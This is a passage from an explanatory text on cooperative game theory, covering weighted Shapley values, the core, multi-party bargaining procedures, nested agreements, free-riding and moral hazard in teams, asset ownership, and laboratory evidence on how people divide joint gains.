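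If A and B together get at least 186 in every order, they also get at least 186 on average, however likely each order is. Every weighted Shapley value is an average of this kind, so in a convex game it is in the core whatever the weights. The share rule's division of 120, 60 and 60 cannot be such an average, because it gives C 60 and C never adds more than 54.

Monderer, Samet and Shapley also proved in 1992 a result in the other direction, which Skoda and Venel restate. In any game, convex or not, every division in the core is a weighted Shapley value for some system of weights, including systems with priority classes. (Yokote (2017) extends the result to games without transferable utility, with weighted egalitarian solutions in place of the Shapley values.)

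We can therefore infer little about who is powerful from the stability of a division. Equal surplus division, with payoffs of 110, 80 and 50, is in the core of the example. The share rule produces these payoffs from equal weights, but the weighted Shapley value requires weights of about 1, 1.02 and 19.5, which would make C some nineteen times as strong as the others.

In games that are not convex, a subgroup can sometimes do better on its own than under the Shapley value. Consider a market with one left glove and two right gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar. The Shapley value gives the left-glove owner and either right-glove owner a combined 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 of a dollar, but the two could sell a pair and share the whole dollar. The only division in the core gives the left-glove owner everything, because if one right-glove owner were paid anything, the other could offer to take less. This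 counts against the Shapley value as a prediction for a competitive market. It is a weaker objection to using the value as a measure of contribution, because each right glove adds a dollar if it arrives after the left glove and before the other right glove.

The weighted Shapley value can be in the core even when the game is not convex. Suppose A and C could earn 120 together instead of 84. B would then add 126 to A but only 120 to A and C, so the game would no longer be convex. Skoda and Venel allow such a fall if increases in other partners' contributions make up for it. When C joins A and B, A's marginal contribution rises by 54, from 156 to 210, and B's falls by 6. With weights of 2 for A and 1 for B, the weighted change is 2 × 54 − 6 = 102. If such sums are never negative, for any group and any larger group that contains it, the value with those weights is in the core. The modified example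 meets this condition, and its payoffs of 151.6, 60.8 and 27.6 are in the core.

### Bargaining with more than two parties

The core shows which divisions a coalition could reject, but it doesn't describe how partners would arrive at one they accept. Alternating offers lead to a single outcome with two patient parties and to almost any outcome with three. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and Value*, present a procedure for any number of parties. Feldman (2002), in *A Dual Model of Cooperative Value*, gives its steps:

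1. A random draw picks one of the current parties to propose a division of what the current group can earn.
2. If everyone accepts, they carry out the proposal and the game ends.
3. If anyone refuses, then with probability ρ the same group tries again.
4. Otherwise the proposer drops out with nothing, and the rest start again as a smaller group.

Delay alone doesn't reduce anyone's payoff here, so the parties settle only because a refusal might shrink the group. A proposer offers each of the others what that party could expect after refusing. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and each partner is equally likely to propose. If C's proposal fails, there is a 10% chance that C drops out and leaves A and B to bargain over 186, where A would expect 108 and B 78. A expects 130 if all three continue, so C offers A 0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 108 = 127.8.

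| Proposer | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138.0 | 82.2 | 19.8 |
| B | 124.2 | 94.8 | 21.0 |
| C | 127.8 | 87.0 | 25.2 |
| Average | 130 | 88 | 22 |

The average is the Shapley value. As ρ approaches 1, the proposer's advantage disappears and all three proposals approach the same division.

A party's expected payoff is an average of its marginal contribution, weighted by its chance of being drawn to propose, and what it would get without each other party, weighted by that party's chance of being drawn. This is the same average as when partners leave a room one at a time, so if the chances of proposing are proportional to fixed weights, the result is the weighted Shapley value.

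In a pure bargaining problem, where only the full group can achieve anything, losing any proposer ends all cooperation. Hart and Mas-Colell show that their procedure then leads to the Nash solution. If a failed proposal could end cooperation among all three partners, instead of removing only the proposer, each partner's gain would be the surplus of 150 times its chance of proposing. Chances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the share rule's payoffs of 120, 60 and 60. Whether the share rule or the weighted Shapley value is the better prediction depends largely on whether the other partners would continue without the one whose proposal failed.

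*Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2010) presents a later procedure that starts from the actions open to each player, instead of a list of coalition values, and lets proposers commit to threats. This procedure also has links to the Shapley value when utility is transferable.

Feldman changes the draw in the 1996 procedure so that each party's chance of proposing is proportional to the payoff it expects. The game itself then determines bargaining power, without a separate score. If A and B bargain alone, with chances of 2/3 and 1/3, A can expect ⅓ × 60 + ⅔ × 156 = 124 and B can expect 62, so their payoffs are in the same two-to-one ratio as their chances. As ρ approaches 1, the procedure leads to the proportional value, under which any two parties would each lose the same proportion of their payoff if the other left.

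For two parties, the proportional value is the same as proportional division. With three, it also depends on what each pair can earn. It is defined only when every coalition has a positive value, so C's stand-alone value of zero has to be treated as a limit. As that value approaches zero, the payoffs approach 176.8, 63.2 and 0, compared with 160, 80 and 0 under proportional division. C ends with nothing because it would hardly ever get to propose in a pair, so it has little to fall back on when all three negotiate. Feldman proves that the proportional value is in the core of every convex game with positive values.

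In 2010, Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel defined the coalitional Nash bargaining solution as the division in the core with the largest product of payoffs. In their model, a randomly chosen player proposes a team and a division in each period, and only one team can form. As the players become very patient, any efficient equilibrium in which strategies don't depend on past offers leads to this solution. Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist, even when the core is not empty.

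Coalitions work here like outside options. Without the core condition, paying each partner 80 would maximise the product of payoffs. A and B would reject that because they could get 186 as a pair, so C's payoff drops to 54 and A and B get 93 each. The share rule can also be restricted to the core. Maximising the weighted product of gains over stand-alone values then gives A 124, B 62 and C 54. A and B again get their 186 between them, and C keeps everything it adds.

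### Agreements inside agreements

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies parties who can form and end binding agreements in every period. An agreement may contain earlier ones. For example, two countries that have linked their carbon markets may link them to a third country's. Everyone covered by a new agreement has to sign it. Ending an agreement also ends any larger one built on it, because one of the larger agreement's signatories no longer exists.

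The signatories of each new agreement divide the surplus it creates, measured against the situation without it. If they use fixed weights, they apply the share rule afresh each time. The order of signing then affects the payoffs per period, as the order of arrival did when partners joined one by one, but now the partners choose the order.

| First to sign | A, B and C after the first agreement | A, B and C once all have signed |
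|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 120, 60, 60 | 120, 60, 60 |
| A and B | 124, 62, 0 | 145.6, 72.8, 21.6 |
| A and C | 72, 30, 12 | 122.4, 55.2, 62.4 |
| B and C | 60, 30, 0 | 120, 60, 60 |

A and B both do best by signing with each other and then admitting C. The resulting payoffs are in the core, although they would not be if the partners applied the share rule to the whole surplus at once.

Heitzig describes a negotiation in which this could happen. A randomly chosen party proposes a move, and anyone may suggest a substitute that needs no consent from outside the original group. The substitute replaces the proposal if all the parties whose consent it needs vote for it. The resulting proposal then needs a unanimous final vote from those it affects, and a failed vote causes a short delay. If C proposes that all three sign at once, A can suggest a substitute in which only A and B sign,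 and it passes without C having a vote on it.

Heitzig proves that full agreement, once reached, lasts however patient the parties are, assuming that it produces a larger total than anything short of it. The proof covers two rules about leaving. Under the first, everyone bound by the outermost agreement must consent to ending it or any part of it. They would all have to expect to gain from the break-up, which is impossible when the total is already as large as it can be.

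Under the second rule, any member of an agreement can end it alone. If a member ends the overall agreement, the parties return to their position before signing, and all of them preferred signing. If a member ends an inner agreement, the result is one that member could have reached a step earlier, and a member who wanted it would have chosen it then instead of signing. The proof does not cover a party that withdraws while the others keep their agreement.

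The two rules can lead to different divisions. Suppose A and C are already partners when B arrives. If all three signed, C would receive 62.4, and A and B would get 177.6 between them, less than the 186 they could earn as a pair. If one member can end an agreement alone, a patient A would leave C and sign with B first. For example, if A values a payoff next period at 90% of the same payoff now, leaving is worth an average of 135.1 per period to A, against 122.4 from signing, so the three-way agreement on C's terms never forms. If ending the partnership needs C's consent, C refuses, and all three sign. The division then lasts even though it is outside the core, because A and B cannot act on their objection.

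Three parties are also sure to reach full agreement (if one member can leave alone, the proof must exclude certain exact ties). The only other possibility is that they form and dissolve partial agreements forever. These agreements can only be between pairs, and whoever dissolves one also helped to form it and can't gain from both moves.

For larger groups, Heitzig proves that full agreement is certain in two further cases:

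- The parties care little enough about the future, and every agreement benefits its signatories. Nobody then ends an agreement, and n parties need at most n − 1 steps.
- Every party prefers its worst full agreement to its best partial one, and any full agreement would last if the parties reached it. The rule that everyone must consent to a break-up guarantees the second part.

The preference condition in the second case is hard to meet. It fails even for A, B and C, because A gets 124 as B's only partner but 120 if all three sign at once.

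Whether four or more parties could cycle for ever is an open question. They can't do so on a fixed schedule, because each party's prospects return to where they started over a full cycle, so at some point the next step would not improve them. At that point the party would rather stay put, and the model gives it some chance of getting its way. A cycle would therefore have to be random, and Heitzig has neither found one nor ruled one out. Computer searches with four parties, over several hundred sets of parameters in each of two economic models, found only equilibria that ended in full agreement.

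Some parties still gain by waiting. In one of these examples, four firms can form a cartel. The least efficient firm earns 2.28 per period when nobody cooperates and 4.31 if all four sign at once. If the other three sign first, it earns 4.33 as an outsider and 4.97 when it joins them later. C doesn't gain by waiting, because A and B's agreement doesn't benefit an outsider. C gets 21.6 by joining last and 60 by signing with both at once.

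The more patient the parties are, the less they lose by waiting. While A and B have signed without C, the group loses 54 each period. If a payoff in the next period is worth 99% of the same payoff now, a one-period delay lowers the group's long-run average by only 0.54. A party hoping for better terms then has little reason to hurry. The effect is the same if the parties are no more patient but can reach agreements faster, for example by using automated negotiators.

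The choice of what to divide matters here. Under what Heitzig calls myopic sharing, the parties divide each period's surplus, as in the table. The order of signing can then permanently change a party's payoff, so holding out can remain worthwhile however patient everyone is. Under far-sighted sharing, the signatories instead divide the gain in their long-term prospects, taking into account the later agreements they expect.

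Very patient parties in a cycle would pass through all of it many times, so none of them could gain much by moving to a different point in it. Full agreement would give each party its weighted share of a gain that does not shrink as patience increases, so sufficiently patient parties would choose it. This argument requires that any full agreement would last, and that payments between the parties don't grow too fast as patience increases. A cycle could survive only if the differences in payoffs within it grew at least in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the value of a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now.

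A second result holds for any degree of patience and either rule about leaving. Under far-sighted sharing, if no agreement ever leaves its signatories jointly worse off in the long term, the signatories never dissolve an agreement, and full agreement forms within n − 1 steps. Heitzig has no general proof that full agreement will form when patient parties use myopic sharing and can each leave on their own. Heitzig considers this case the most realistic for agreements between countries, since most treaties let any member withdraw.

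## Does the way a surplus is shared change its size?

The partnership of A, B and C has so far been worth 240 under every rule, so the partners could only argue over who gets what. In most partnerships the total also depends on how hard the partners work, which depends on what they will get. Suppose C could do an extra job that costs it 10 in time and effort and raises the surplus by 15. Together the three would be 5 better off. But C, with 40% of the surplus, would receive only 6 of the 15 and bear the whole cost of 10, so it doesn't do the job.

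Economists call this free-riding. It comes from normalising the shares to add up to one, which means a partner can keep everything it adds only if the others get nothing. Raising C's share to 70% would make the job worthwhile for C, but it would leave A and B with 30% between them and little reason to do extra jobs of their own.

### Two partners choosing their effort

Suppose two partners agree on shares s₁ and s₂, which add up to one, and then choose efforts a₁ and a₂ at the same time. Their joint value is 2√(a₁a₂), and each partner i bears an effort cost of aᵢ²/2. Neither earns anything alone, so the whole joint value is surplus.

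To maximize the total after costs, each partner would work until a little more effort added as much to the joint value as it cost. For the first partner that means √(a₂/a₁) = a₁, and for the second √(a₁/a₂) = a₂. Both equations hold when a₁ = a₂ = 1, which gives a joint value of 2, costs of ½ each, and a net total of 1.

A partner looking after itself counts only its share of what it adds, so the first stops when

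s₁√(a₂/a₁) = a₁

Multiplying both sides by a₁ gives a₁² = s₁√(a₁a₂), and in the same way a₂² = s₂√(a₁a₂). Multiplying these two equations together gives (a₁a₂)² = s₁s₂ × a₁a₂, so if both efforts are positive, a₁a₂ = s₁s₂. The joint value is therefore 2√(s₁s₂). The two costs add up to ½(s₁ + s₂)√(s₁s₂), which is ½√(s₁s₂) because the shares sum to one. Subtracting the costs leaves

net total = 1.5 × √(s₁s₂)

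| Shares | Efforts | Joint value | Net total | First partner's net payoff | Second partner's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.57 and 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.487 | 0.162 |
| 83.3% and 16.7% | 0.56 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.466 | 0.093 |

Even equal partners lose a quarter of the surplus they could have had. Partners with scores of 5 to 1, whose shares are in the last row, lose 44%.

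The last row is also worse for the stronger partner than the row above. Each partner bears costs in proportion to its share, so its net payoff is its share of the net total, or 1.5 × s₁ × √(s₁(1 − s₁)) for the first partner. In logarithms, the part that varies is 1.5 ln s₁ + 0.5 ln(1 − s₁), which is largest when

1.5/s₁ = 0.5/(1 − s₁)

and so s₁ = 3/4. A partner free to name its own share would ask for 75%, and the total would fall to 0.65. Beyond that point the other partner's effort drops too fast for a bigger slice to make up for it, and at 100% the other partner does nothing and there is nothing to take. A partner with a score of 5 to 1 would gain by having it marked down to 3 to 1.

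There is a second equilibrium, in which neither partner makes any effort. If one partner does nothing, the other's work produces nothing, so the other does nothing too. This equilibrium is unstable. With equal shares, if one partner made an effort of just 0.001, the other's best reply would be 0.063. The first would then reply with 0.25 and the other with 0.40, and their efforts would keep rising toward 0.5. The zero-effort equilibrium still matters when the partners distrust each other so much that neither will make any effort first.

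The loss grows with the number of partners. If the joint value is n times the geometric mean of n efforts and the costs are the same as before, partners with equal shares each make only 1/n of the best effort, and they achieve

(2n − 1) / n²

of the best total. That is 75% for two partners, 56% for three and 19% for ten.

Suppose the surplus of A, B and C works this way, and 150 is their total gain, net of effort, if everyone does their best. Equal shares would then produce a surplus of 83.3, and the power weights of 2, 1 and 2 would produce 79.4. C would gain about 32 instead of 60. Nearly all of the loss comes from sharing at all rather than from the inequality of these weights.

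### When equal shares produce the most

The example favours equality because neither partner's effort produces anything without the other's. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that joint projects do best when one person has most of the stake, since that person will see the job done even if nobody else helps. Ray, Baland and Dagnelie (2007), in *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects*, worked out when that is true. In their model, the partners are identical except for their shares, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one partner's effort can replace another's. It is zero when the efforts are useful only in fixed proportions, infinite when they are interchangeable, and 1 in the two-partner example.

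If the elasticity is 2 or less, equal shares give the largest net total, and any step towards equality raises it. Above 2, equal shares are not the best division for some group sizes. Olson's argument holds when the elasticity is infinite and only the sum of the efforts matters, as it might for contributions to a lobbying fund. It applies poorly to an irrigation system, where one farmer's clean channel is of little use if the neighbours let theirs silt up. Ray and colleagues also prove that, whatever the elasticity, a division with three or more different positive shares is never the best.

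The threshold of 2 applies when each unit of effort costs the same as the last. If each extra unit costs more than the last, equal shares are best over an even wider range. With the costs used above and a joint value of a₁ + a₂, each partner's effort equals its share. The net total is 0.75 with equal shares and 0.5 if one partner takes everything.

These results depend on the partners being equally productive. If the joint value were 2 × a₁^(2/3) × a₂^(1/3), so that the first partner's effort counted for twice as much, the net total would be largest when the first partner received about 61%. Giving a larger share to a partner whose effort matters more can therefore increase the net total. Bargaining power alone doesn't justify a larger share in this way, because a partner can be powerful even if its effort doesn't matter at all.

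### No balanced contract gets the best effort

Partners don't have to use fixed percentages. They could pay bonuses above a target, or fine everyone when results are poor. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no such scheme works if it always pays out exactly what the team produces. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the assumptions and fills in gaps in the proof:

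- Nobody can observe individual efforts, so pay can depend only on total output.
- Output rises smoothly with each person's effort, and never at an increasing rate.
- Everyone values money one for one and has a smooth cost of effort that rises at least in proportion to the effort.
- The best plan needs some effort from everybody and leaves a positive surplus.
- Payments add up to output, whatever the output turns out to be. Some of them may be negative.

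Under these conditions, no sharing rule makes the best efforts an equilibrium. The argument is short when pay varies smoothly with output. At the best efforts, each partner needs exactly one unit of pay to make up for the effort of producing one more unit of output. Each must therefore receive the whole of any extra unit, which is impossible with two or more partners.

The argument is longer for contracts with sudden jumps in pay. Suppose one partner slacks just enough to lower output by a small amount, ε. Near the best efforts, this saves the slacker about ε in effort, so to deter it the contract must cut that partner's pay by at least ε. Since output doesn't show which of the n partners caused the shortfall, the contract must cut everyone's pay by that much, or at least nε in all. But if payments always add up to output, total pay falls by only ε.

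The partners can solve the problem if they are willing to give up the joint value whenever it falls short of a target. In the two-partner example, a contract could pay each of them 1 if the joint value reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. A partner who slacked would save at most ½ and lose 1, so both make the best effort. But if the joint value turns out to be 1.99, the contract requires them to give up all of it, and both would rather cancel the contract and share the money.

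Someone outside the team could hold its members to it by keeping whatever they don't receive. In Holmstrom's account, a principal does this. He suggests that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships that distribute everything among the people who do the work. But a principal who collects 1.99 when the team narrowly misses its target has a reason to hope for or arrange a narrow miss.

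### Partnerships that escape the theorem

Holmstrom's theorem applies only when output responds smoothly to every partner's effort. *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships* (Legros and Matthews, 1993) gives the exact condition under which a partnership can get efficient effort with a balanced budget. Many partnerships meet it, including those with Leontief technologies, in which efforts are useful only in fixed proportions.

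If the joint value in the example is instead twice the smaller of the two efforts, the best efforts are still 1 each, for a net total of 1. When the shares are equal and the second partner makes an effort of 1, each bit of effort by the first adds twice its size to the joint value, and the first partner keeps half of that. This covers the cost of extra effort up to an effort of 1, so both partners can make the best effort and no surplus is lost. With shares of 5 to 1, the weaker partner stops at 1/3, effort beyond that by the stronger one adds nothing, and the net total is at most 0.56. Equal shares don't guarantee the best efforts, because each partner works only as hard as it expects the other to, so any matching pair of efforts from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium.

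Holmstrom's theorem also generally doesn't apply if each partner has only a limited number of possible actions. Suppose two partners can each either work or slack, and the result is 2 if both work, 1.2 if only the first slacks and 1.1 if only the second does. A result of 1.2 shows that the first partner slacked. The first can then pay a fine to the second, which keeps the budget balanced. The theorem's proof relies on each partner being able to cause the same small shortfall, which is impossible here.

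Where the best effort is out of reach, Legros and Matthews show that many partnerships can still come close if one partner takes an inefficient action with a small probability. Suppose the first partner occasionally does as little as possible. If the second is working as agreed, output then falls to a known floor. Output below that floor proves that the second partner slacked as well, and the contract can impose a heavy fine, which nobody has to pay as long as both keep to the plan. The less often the first partner does this, the less output the partners lose but the larger the fine has to be, so how close they can get to the best total is limited only by how much a partner could pay.

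Aversion to risk can help too. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, studies a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one randomly chosen member of the team when output is low. That member collects what the others pay, so no money leaves the partnership. Risk-averse members fear this lottery more than its average payoff would suggest, which can be enough to keep them all working.

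### Working together again and again

Most partners expect to deal with each other more than once, so they can punish slacking by working less later. Suppose the two partners play the original game every year with equal shares, and both start with the best effort, which gives each of them 0.5 a year. A partner who slacks does best with an effort of 0.63, and gets 0.595 that year. Both partners see that the joint value has fallen short of 2, and from the next year on they switch to the one-year equilibrium, which gives them 0.375 each. Neither gains by slacking if they value money next year at least 43% as much as money now.

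With shares of 55% and 45%, the figure for the weaker partner rises to 65%, because it gains less from cooperating. At the best efforts, a partner with less than a quarter of the joint value would receive less than the ½ that its effort costs, so no amount of patience would make it cooperate. *Inequality and a Repeated Joint Project* finds more generally that unequal shares require more patience, and that beyond a certain inequality, full efficiency is impossible unless the partners redistribute some of the gains. When one group cooperates and another free-rides in that model, more inequality can raise or lower total effort.

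These partners can tell at once that someone slacked. When luck also affects results, a bad year may be nobody's fault. Radner proved that, under a convexity condition, partners who care only about their long-run average payoff can still sustain efficient efforts, even if they never see what the others do. They can wait to punish until the record shows beyond reasonable doubt that somebody is slacking, and no finite period of punishment lowers an average taken over an endless future.

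Any impatience at all can undo this, as Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) showed in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*. In their two-partner project, the chance of success is the sum of the efforts. If success pays each partner 1 and an effort of a costs 2.8a², the average payoffs per period are:

| | Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Payoff of each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
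| Playing once | 0.18 | 36% | 0.268 |
| Best repeated equilibrium with any discounting | 0.50 | 100% | 0.300 |
| Best possible | 0.36 | 71% | 0.357 |

The best the partners can do is work too hard, at efforts of 0.5 instead of the more sensible 0.36. At 0.5 the project cannot fail unless someone slacks, so after any failure both partners return permanently to their one-period efforts. At 0.36 the project fails 29% of the time by bad luck. To keep effort up, the partners would have to punish each other after these failures, and they would lose more from the punishments than they gained by working less.

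Value is lost when both partners are under suspicion, because each must do worse after a failure. If only one were under suspicion, the other could collect that partner's fines and pay its rewards, and no value would be lost. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that the example is representative of such partnerships, so an agreement that works for perfectly patient partners may be a poor guide to what very patient ones can achieve.

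### When the bargaining comes after the investment

All these partners fix their shares before they start work. If they invest first and bargain later, what they invested is already spent and doesn't affect the negotiation. Two equally strong partners in the original example would then split the joint value equally, foresee this, and make efforts of 0.5, just as with fixed equal shares. Timing matters when the partners differ in strength. A partner with five times the other's power would like to promise in advance to take only 75%, but the promise is worthless if that partner can reopen the terms once the work is done, because it will then want 83.3%.

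Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, assume that people cannot write useful contracts about their investments or future trade. They also rule out profit-sharing agreements, which are useless if no court can verify costs and revenues, and of limited value if a partner can threaten to withhold cooperation. People therefore invest in their skills first and divide the proceeds later according to the Shapley value.

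In this model, owning an asset means having the right to exclude others from using it. Ownership affects what each coalition could earn, and so what each person can expect from the later bargaining. Hart and Moore's example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to this customer and nothing to anyone else. The skipper can spend 100 to learn the history of the local islands, which adds another 240. Either can use what they learned without the other, as long as they have the yacht.

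| Owner of the yacht | Chef's return | Skipper's return | Who invests | Total after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 80 | 120 | Skipper | 140 |
| Chef | 120 | 80 | Chef | 140 |
| Customer | 120 | 120 | Both | 280 |

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's and the customer's consent to earn anything from the new skill. A three-way split gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the cost of learning it. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer's consent and gets 120. The customer should therefore own the yacht, even though the customer invests nothing, because the others need the customer's agreement anyway.

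The general results follow the same logic of reducing the number of people who can hold up an investment:

- If only one person invests, that person should own all the assets.
- Someone without whom an asset adds nothing to other people's investments should own it.
- Assets that are useless apart, such as the yacht's galley and its hull, should have the same owner.
- No more than one person should be able to veto the use of an asset.
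- If an asset is productive only with more than half of a group of key people, they should control it by majority vote. Hart and Moore offer this as a possible explanation of partnerships.

The rule against several vetoes applies to investments in people's own skills. If two people build something to sell, a sole owner would take all the proceeds, leaving the other no reason to help, so joint ownership may be better.

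Hart and Moore note that their results carry over to other divisions, including the weighted Shapley value, though the amounts still depend on the weights. The chef needs at least 100 of the 240, or about 42%, to make the investment worthwhile. If the customer had twice the chef's weight, the chef would get only 80 even with the customer as owner, so nobody would learn the new cuisine.

Under their assumptions, everybody invests too little. The main assumption is that an investment is worth at least as much in a larger group with more assets as in a smaller one. Without it, people may invest too much, as A might in this example. Suppose A can make an investment that adds 12 to the value of certain coalitions, and the partners then divide the new total either by the share rule with the power weights or by the Shapley value.

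| Coalitions whose value rises by 12 | Change in the total | A's gain, share rule | A's gain, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coalition that includes A | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A and B, and the full partnership | 12 | 4.8 | 6 |
| The full partnership only | 12 | 4.8 | 4 |
| A alone only | 0 | 7.2 | 4 |

If the investment costs 5, A should make it in the first three cases but not in the last. Under the share rule, A makes it in the first and the last. In the last case, A spends 5 to improve a business it will never run alone, only to raise its stand-alone value at the other two's expense. The Shapley value does better at this cost, since A also invests in the second case and doesn't make the useless investment in the last. But if the investment costs 3, A makes the useless investment under either rule. Hart and Moore point out that when people invest too much, it can help to give assets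 to someone who will hold them up.

### Investment in a joint venture

In Pant and Yu's model, firms fix their shares before investing, but each firm also counts part of its partner's payoff as its own, in proportion to how much it depends on that partner. In the two-effort example with equal shares, if each partner counted half of the other's payoff, both would act as if their shares were 75%, and the net total would rise from 0.75 to 0.94. Pant and Yu stress that this is self-interest, not kindness, because a firm that relies on its partner needs the partner to do well.

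Pant and Yu apply the model to S-LCD, a company that Samsung and Sony ran together from 2004 to 2011 to make large LCD panels. Sony put in about $2 billion and promised to buy panels, while Samsung had the factories and the expertise. Pant and Yu rate Sony's dependence on Samsung at 0.86 and Samsung's on Sony at 0.64, which they round down to 0.8 and 0.6 in their simulations. They set bargaining power at 1.1 for Samsung and 0.9 for Sony, so Samsung gets 55% of the synergy and Sony gets 45%.

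They then calculate how much more the firms would invest with the venture than without it, using two formulas for what an investment produces by itself.

| What an investment of a produces by itself | Investment without the venture | Investment with it | Increase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × ln(1 + a) | 19.0 | 26.87 | 41% | 58/60 |
| a^0.75 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 166% | 46/60 |

Without the venture, each party invests until one more unit would return no more than it costs. With the logarithmic function, this happens when 20/(1 + a) = 1, so a = 19.

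Pant and Yu drew up the 60-point scale themselves, giving points when the simulated results fall within ranges they consider realistic for S-LCD. The increase in investment accounts for most of the difference between the two scores, because they put the historical increase at 15% to 50%. Elsewhere they give the acceptable range as 20% to 100%, and they apply a penalty above 80%. They also chose the 20 in the logarithm and the strength of the synergy by trying several values and keeping those that scored best on this venture. A score of 58 therefore shows that the model can fit the case after tuning, but doesn't show that it could have predicted it.

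More than 22,000 trials support the comparison, with very small p-values. Each trial is a run of the model with altered settings, not an observation of a firm. The trials show that the logarithm reliably scores higher on this scale, but they do not show whether the scale measures anything important about joint ventures.

None of this tests the share rule, because the shares are an input. Pant and Yu based them on the venture's ownership, which was 50% plus one share for Samsung and 50% minus one share for Sony, and on its revenue-sharing arrangements. Other shares would also hardly change the results. Solving the model's equations with the logarithm gives an average increase of about 37% if Sony takes the whole synergy and about 43% if Samsung does. Both are within the 15% to 50% range, so a high score is compatible with any division.

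The most interesting use of the model would be to predict how a shift in bargaining power changes investment. Pant and Yu suppose that Sony finds a second supplier, which lowers its dependence to 0.61 and raises its share of the synergy to 51%. They report that Sony would invest more, 25.3 instead of 22.9, although 22.9 does not match the 26.87 they found with the same settings. Their equations instead imply that Sony's investment would fall slightly, from about 27.0 to 26.1, because Sony would care less about Samsung's payoff, even though it would keep more of the synergy.

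## How do people and firms divide joint gains in practice?

Laboratory experiments can test these rules directly, because the experimenter decides what each party could earn alone and in every smaller group. Participants then bargain over real money, and the experimenter compares their agreements with the payments under each rule. An experiment can distinguish two rules only if they lead to different payments, and in many designs they don't. For instance, if nobody can earn anything alone and people value money linearly, dividing the whole equally, dividing the surplus equally and Nash's symmetric solution all lead to the same payments.

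Researchers also disagree about what the results mean. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) call bargaining a "black box" even after more than half a century of attention from economists. Some think the results broadly match the predictions of game theory, while others think people's concern for one another's payoffs explains them better.

### Two bargainers

An alternative worth less than an equal split should raise its holder's payoff if it is a disagreement payoff, but not if it is an outside option. Binmore and colleagues tested both predictions in a 1989 experiment. The outside-option prediction, that an alternative doesn't affect the deal unless its holder would do better by leaving, performed well compared with the conventional prediction, which treats the alternative as a disagreement payoff.

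This is good evidence of how an outside option affects bargaining, but weaker evidence of people's motives. When the outside option is poor, strategic bargainers split equally, and so do people who think equal splits are fair. When it is worth 60 out of 100, strategic bargainers settle on 60 and 40. Someone who prefers equality might offer the same split, because the other person would refuse anything less than 60.

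Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had subjects bargain with changing opponents. A random draw gave the two sides unequal disagreement payoffs, which both could see. Some subjects bargained freely. Others played a game in which both sides stated a demand at the same time and received their disagreement payoffs if the demands totaled more than the amount available.

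Under Nash's symmetric solution, a bargainer should gain 5 when their own disagreement payoff rises by 10 and lose 5 when their opponent's does. The subjects gained or lost only about half as much, roughly 2.5. This was true in both early and late rounds, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. The result also held in both formats, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference.

Unequal bargaining weights can't explain these responses either. A bargainer with weight w should gain 10 × (1 − w) from the rise in its own disagreement payoff, so a gain of 2.5 implies a weight of 0.75. It should lose 10w from the rise in its opponent's disagreement payoff, so a loss of 2.5 implies a weight of 0.25. No single weight fits both responses, so the share rule fails here whatever scores an analyst chooses.

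Anbarci and Feltovich prove that standard models of self-interested bargainers can't explain why people respond so weakly to disagreement payoffs, even if the models allow for risk aversion. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can explain it. The results resemble a compromise halfway between equal division and Nash's solution. If two people divide 100 and their disagreement payoffs are 30 and 0, the first would get 57.5, compared with 50 under equal division and 65 under Nash's solution. This doesn't show that each pair compromises, because the same average could arise if half the pairs split equally and the other half followed Nash.

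People may have made little use of their disagreement payoffs because they had received them by luck and felt no right to benefit from them, but that can't be the whole explanation. In Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, subjects earned these payoffs and still responded to them less than theory predicts. About a quarter of the time, one side's disagreement payoff was more than half the total, so an equal split would have left that side worse off than no deal. But earning the payoffs makes power and entitlement harder to separate, because a high earner could receive more as a reward for effort or by threatening to refuse a deal.

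### What impartial observers choose

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, removed bargaining power from the experiment. In sessions at Brown University, they asked 286 people to divide money among three recipients, after telling them what each pair and the full trio could earn. Nobody could earn anything alone. The deciders received a fixed fee for each decision, so they had nothing to gain from favouring anyone.

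In one version, the recipients answered quiz questions to earn items such as left and right shoes, which had value only in matching sets. In another, the experimenters assigned the same items at random. The third version used imaginary musicians who could perform as duos or as a trio, and made all the amounts ten times as large.

The table shows four of the seven games and the average choices in the quiz version, in dollars.

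| Pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 earn | Trio earns | Equal split | Shapley value | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 0, 0 | 60 | 20, 20, 20 | 30, 30, 0 | 24.3, 24.4, 11.3 |
| 40, 40, 0 | 40 | 13.3, 13.3, 13.3 | 26.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 17.7, 11.4, 10.9 |
| 40, 40, 0 | 70 | 23.3, 23.3, 23.3 | 36.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 27.7, 21.6, 20.7 |
| 80, 60, 40 | 90 | 30, 30, 30 | 40, 30, 20 | 34.0, 29.0, 26.9 |

Average choices were always close to a mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value, and nearly the same mixture fit every game. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both the quiz version and the random version, and 0.61 for the musicians. These estimates exclude twelve deciders who chose unequal amounts even when the recipients were interchangeable.

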